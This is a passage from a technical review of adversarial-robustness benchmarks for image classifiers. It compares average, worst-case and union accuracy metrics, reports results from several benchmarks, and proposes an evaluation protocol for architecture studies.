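|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 69.79% |
| PGD training, random budgets | 87.59% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% | 71.23% |
| TCN, given the true budget | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 74.66% |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% | 73.14% |
| TCN, always set to 0 | 93.85% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% | 62.31% |

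The third row assumes that the defender knows the attacker's budget, which is rarely true. No single setting gives both 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% at 8/255. The fourth row is the fairer comparison, and TCN still beats ordinary PGD training there at every budget shown.

The advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet version of TCN had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, the largest budget, while the same architecture trained only at that budget had 39.61%. The TCN network replaced five networks but lost almost half of the robustness at that budget.

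### Perturbations left out of training

TCN also did well at budgets it was not trained on. At 5/255 it had 64.04% accuracy, compared with 60.05% for PGD training at 8/255, and at 7/255 it had 51.35% against 48.70%. But every perturbation allowed at 5/255 or 7/255 is also allowed at 8/255, which TCN did train on. These results show that TCN interpolates well between budgets, but they don't test its robustness to a different norm or to blur.

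CAS covers far more kinds of perturbation, but its main experiments use the same 21 attacks for fine-tuning and testing. A gain on those attacks could come from features that resist many changes or from a separate adjustment to each attack, and only testing on an attack left out of the list can distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues' preliminary experiment gives some reason to expect that robustness trained on norm-bounded attacks will carry over to semantic ones, and less reason to expect the reverse.

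The penalties on feature variation and output changes that Dai and colleagues tested still give the clearest gains against attacks missing from training, but networks trained with them failed on most images when the attacker could freely choose the attack.

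## What robustness benchmarks should test and report

A leaderboard number usually gives the accuracy of one trained network under one attack at one budget. It sets an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy within a single perturbation set, but it is poor evidence about the architecture because training differs between entries. When a test covers several perturbations, a single score is also hard to interpret because the results can be combined in very different ways.

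### Average, worst and union scores

Suppose a network withstands attack 1 on images 1 to 6 of a ten-image test and attack 2 on images 5 to 10. Its accuracy is 60% under each attack, so its average and worst single-attack scores are both 60%. It withstands both attacks only on images 5 and 6, so its union accuracy is 20%. A second network that withstands both attacks on images 1 to 6 has the same average and worst scores, but a union accuracy of 60%.

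The average score measures robustness against an attacker who picks an attack at random, and the worst score measures it against one who uses the single most damaging attack on every image. Union accuracy measures robustness against an attacker who can try every attack on each image and keep whichever works.

Separate accuracies only limit what the union can be:

1 − (sum of the error rates) ≤ union accuracy ≤ lowest single accuracy

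If each of nine attacks leaves a model with 90% accuracy, its union accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%. Calculating it requires the result for every image under every attack.

### Strong attacks on a fixed set

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with one fixed budget per norm. Before it existed, researchers often tested new ℓ∞ attacks on the same few public networks from Mądry and colleagues. *RobustBench* (2020) warns that some attacks may already have overfitted to those networks, which is the reverse of a network overfitting to an attack.

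RobustBench generally admits only networks with usable gradients, no random components and no optimisation loop during prediction. These rules exclude many defences that only mask their gradients. A fixed test can still encourage designers to tailor their networks to it, so the maintainers also accept results from attacks adapted to a particular network, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. They want to list the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it.

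RobustBench was still the standard reference in 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July, took many of its test models from RobustBench and used AutoAttack as the baseline for its own attacks. RobustBench's adversarial-attack leaderboards cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations.

### Nine attack types at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, recolouring, StAdv, elastic, two JPEG attacks and a perceptual attack.

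Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each accuracy with that of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against that very attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (network's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy)

A network with 30% accuracy against an attack scores 75 if the specialist has 40%, and 50 if the specialist has 60%. One leaderboard averages these scores over all attacks, and the other uses the lowest score.

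The best average was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since no specialist exceeds 100% accuracy, a ratio of 3.30 means the network had at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label would have 10% accuracy under any attack.

Different networks lead the two leaderboards. The three with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on the average and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Training on more norms didn't guarantee a higher average. A network trained only on ℓ2, with a million synthetic images, averaged 65.44, while one trained on three norms without extra data averaged 63.54.

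The ratio has a weakness at high attack strengths. If the specialist has 2% accuracy and the network has 0%, the network's worst-case score is zero, even though hardly anything could have resisted that attack.

Dai and colleagues also measure stability by comparing a network's accuracy under a training attack with its accuracy under other attacks of similar difficulty. They divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty and report the largest ratio. This ratio can become very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult, and a network that always gives the same answer would be rated perfectly stable because its accuracy would never change.

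They trained four ResNets against a perceptual attack, and the two smaller ones generally had better average scores over all nine attack types. They suggest that larger networks overfit more to the attacks seen in training. But the larger networks were also less accurate on clean images, so the shared training recipe may have suited them less well.

### Attacks kept out of training

Testing on many attacks is less informative if designers trained on the same ones. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a set of test attacks that designers should not use in training. The 2019 version had six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. For each, the score is

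UAR = 100 × (network's accuracy, summed over six sizes) / (best adversarially trained accuracy, summed over the same sizes)

and the overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks. Summing before dividing keeps one nearly impossible attack size from dominating. If a network has 60% and 0% accuracy at two sizes, and the reference values are 80% and 2%, its score is 60/82, or 73. Averaging the two separate ratios would give 37.5.

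The scores of ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes show how a narrow test can reward the wrong choice. The ℓ∞ budgets are in brightness levels:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score under ℓ∞ | mUAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a budget of 4. Between 4 and 16, the ℓ∞ score rises another 17 points while mUAR falls by almost 5, so a designer who chose by the ℓ∞ score would end up with lower clean accuracy and less resistance to the unseen attacks.

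The later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has eight core attacks for the final test and eleven others that designers may use for tuning. Its metric, UA2, is the plain average of accuracy under the eight core attacks at a medium strength, which a study with human viewers checked for images that had become unrecognisable. These are results on the full ImageNet:

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
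|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, trained on ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |

ConvNeXt-base narrowly leads ViT-base under ℓ∞ but trails it by 3.5 points on the unseen attacks. DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained without labels, has the highest UA2, at 27.7%. The last column is also an upper bound on each network's union accuracy, and it is far below UA2 in every row.

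An average over several attacks can depend heavily on one of them. The paper recommends ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, partly because the ℓ2 adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 3.9 points higher than the ℓ∞ one. But under the JPEG attack, the ℓ2-trained model had 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained model had 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks they averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively, so JPEG accounts for the entire lead. The ResNet-50 comparison is therefore weak support on its own, though the recommendation may well be right, since the 2019 results also favour ℓ2, with a best mUAR of 50.7 against 42.3 for ℓ∞.

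### Attacks on images from a different source

A deployed classifier may face attacks on images that already differ from its training data, such as foggy photographs. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests this combination. For each of two datasets, it uses the 15 common corruptions at five severities, and four alternative collections of images with the same classes. It also tests six unseen attacks on ordinary test images.

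Their score is the mean of two figures. The first is accuracy under attack, averaged separately over the corruptions and the alternative collections, with the two results then averaged. The second is mean accuracy under the six unseen attacks. The first figure alone takes 80 attack runs for a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet network, so they replaced AutoAttack with MM5, which is about 32 times as fast and gives similar results.

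They analysed 706 robust models, including these CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ∞. The names in the first column are training methods:

| Method and network | Ordinary images, ℓ∞ | Shifted images, ℓ∞ | Unseen attacks | Overall | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 to 2 |
| HAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 22 to 57 |
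| HE, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 to 3 |
| FBF, PreActResNet-18 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 111 to 112 |

HAT fell in the ranking because Gaussian noise cut its accuracy under attack by 46 points, compared with an average of 9. HE rose 67 places because it did unusually well under the unseen attacks. After a rise that large, HE should be tested with an attack adapted to it, in case its gradients are masked.

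The most robust networks lose the most percentage points of robust accuracy when conditions change, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that progress brings diminishing returns. BDM lost 31 points and FBF lost 18, but BDM kept 57% of its original robust accuracy and FBF kept 58%, so BDM's larger loss mostly reflects its higher starting point.

In their results, robust accuracy on ordinary images predicted robust accuracy on many kinds of shifted images well, with a nearly linear relationship, which partly justifies the narrow leaderboards. But it poorly predicted accuracy under attacks that no norm limits, such as recolouring and pixel displacement. Researchers with a limited budget would therefore learn more from adding a few such attacks than from repeating an ℓ∞ attack on another collection of photographs.

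### Measuring the smallest harmful change

All of these scores require someone to choose budgets. A minimum-norm attack instead searches each image for the smallest change that causes an error. If d(x) is the size of that change for image x, then robust accuracy at any budget is

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

so a single run gives the whole curve. Suppose five images need changes of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 brightness levels to fool network A, while network B fails at 7 levels on all five. At a budget of 6 levels, B has 100% accuracy and A has 60%. At 8 levels, B has 0% and A has 40%.

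Such crossings also occur in real networks. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests, a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 led one trained at 8/255 by 2.8 points when the attack budget was 2/255. They were level at 4/255, and the first model trailed by 6.5 points at 8/255. A leaderboard that used only one attack budget would show only one of these three results.

Attacks need comparing too, because a weak search overestimates d(x). AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that *Adversarial Frontiers* builds on, runs a pool of attacks and keeps the smallest change that any of them found for each image. This gives the lowest curve that the pool can produce. AttackBench then scores each attack by

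(area that the attack removes under the accuracy curve) / (area that the whole pool removes)

where 1 means that the attack alone did as well as the pool. If the pool removes an area of 4 and one attack removes 3, that attack scores 0.75. The score depends on the pool, so an attack can look excellent because its competitors are poor.

*Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks into ensembles instead of ranking them individually. Its algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improves the score most per query. The paper built ensembles this way on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 networks under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack's curve was linearly interpolated between ten measured budgets,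 which may have slightly disadvantaged it.

The comparison is closer at the standard budgets. Under ℓ2, the ensembles lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack, and on one ImageNet network they lowered it from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack lowered it by an average of 0.2 points more than the ensembles. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can't replace Square Attack or an adapted attack on a network that masks its gradients.

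As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the robustness ranking. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of networks swapped order at budgets above the standard one, so a ranking at 8/255 or 4/255 seems a fair guide to rankings at larger ℓ∞ budgets but a worse guide to those at smaller budgets.

To rank networks without choosing a budget, the paper uses the area under each curve. This area equals the average of d(x), with zero for images that the network mislabels from the start. The Defense Optimality Index is this average divided by the average, over all images, of the largest d(x) that any network in the comparison achieved. In the five-image example, both networks average 7 levels and would get the same index, although one is clearly better at 6 levels and the other at 8. The index is useful for sorting a long list, but a designer with a particular budget should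 look at the curves.

No single index removes the differences between norms. The network that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Of two ResNet-18s from the same earlier paper, the one trained on ℓ∞ ranked 16th under ℓ1 and the one trained on ℓ2 ranked second.

### A protocol for architecture studies

An architecture study has to show that the chosen network's advantage survives outside the test that selected it. The designer should therefore decide which perturbations matter and divide them up before the search begins. For a search that uses ℓ∞ accuracy, the division might be:

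| Purpose | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture | PGD under ℓ∞ |
| Tuning the training recipe | PGD under ℓ2, and the four spare corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Final test, same perturbation set | AutoAttack and an adapted attack under ℓ∞ |
| Final test, new perturbation types | ℓ1, pixel displacement, recolouring and the 15 common corruptions |

Benchmarks have to keep whole perturbation types out of architecture selection and tuning. A new budget under the same norm is too similar to the attack used for tuning, and elastic distortion is a poor substitute for an unseen attack if the designer has already tuned on pixel displacement.

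The final test should include some architectures that the search rejected and a few random ones of similar size, all trained with the same recipes. The designer also has to name the winner before seeing the final results, because picking the best of ten finalists by their final scores would turn the final test into another round of selection.

An adapted attack is designed around how a particular network works. If the network rounds its inputs, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients. If it contains random components, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. Designing these attacks takes human effort, so it makes sense only for the top-scoring network and those with scores close to it.

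Benchmarks should train each finalist architecture several times from different random starting weights and report the spread in accuracy for every perturbation. They should also use enough test images to keep sampling error small. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000.

Comparing two networks on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, only network A is right on 60 and only network B is right on 40. A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples would give a standard error of about 2.2 points and hide a difference that is probably real.

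The published results should include clean accuracy, accuracy under each perturbation at several budgets, and the average, worst and union scores. Releasing the outcome for every image under each attack would let others calculate the union over any set of the tested attacks. For 180 attacks and 10,000 images, storing each outcome as a yes or no takes only 225 kilobytes.

Benchmarks should supplement these results with feature variance, measured near the output and divided by the distance between classes. A finalist with an unusually high value should get more tests, but a low value doesn't justify skipping any. *Auto-ART* uses a related index of how well a network's features separate the classes, and reports that computing it is about 30 times as fast as running an attack. The index's rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two disagreed on the order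 of up to one pair of networks in ten. The evidence for the index comes from convolutional networks, and agreement with AutoAttack doesn't show that it predicts robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

### Cost, realism and narrow threats

Broad tests take a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues limited their leaderboard to CIFAR-10 partly because running 180 attacks on large ImageNet networks would have taken too long. An architecture study can avoid most of this computation by running the broad tests only on its finalists. If six finalists are each trained three times, attacking 1,000 images on each of the 18 networks with 12,000 queries per image requires about 108 million gradient computations per norm. That is less than a tenth of the number needed to score all of NAS-Bench-201 with 20-step PGD.

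Two shortcuts reduce the computation further. Someone who only needs union accuracy can run each attack only on the images the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones, but this doesn't measure accuracy under each attack separately. With minimum-norm attacks, more queries can only lower a network's curve. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends rejecting the candidate without running the other 8,000.

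A longer list of attacks doesn't remove the danger of overfitting. Even if nobody trains on the test attacks, researchers will keep and publish the methods that happen to do well on them. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, points out that a defence's resistance to one attack reveals little about which others it will resist. So nobody can show that eight or nine attacks represent all the rest. Benchmarks can reduce the problem by regularly adding new attacks and running them on older networks, whose designers couldn't have prepared for them.

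A single unreasonably strong attack can determine a worst-case score. The 2019 ImageNet-UA protocol allowed some attacks to become strong enough to confuse people, and a network shouldn't lose points for failing on an image that no person could label. The later version checked the images with human viewers, which deals with the clearest cases. If an operator knows roughly how often each attack occurs, the framework of Dai and colleagues also allows an average weighted by those frequencies. This average is reasonable for accidental damage but risky against a deliberate attacker, who will use a rare attack more often once it works.

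A narrow test is sometimes the right one. A factory that photographs bottles with a fixed camera, on a computer network that outsiders can't reach, should test for dirt on the lens, blur and sensor noise, and has little reason to test for ℓ1 attacks. An operator who is sure that attackers can make only one kind of change can judge models on that change alone, provided the search for harmful examples is strong. But it is hard to know that the threat will stay narrow, and a test limited to past attacks can miss new ones. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* gives the example of online advertisers, who altered the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation.
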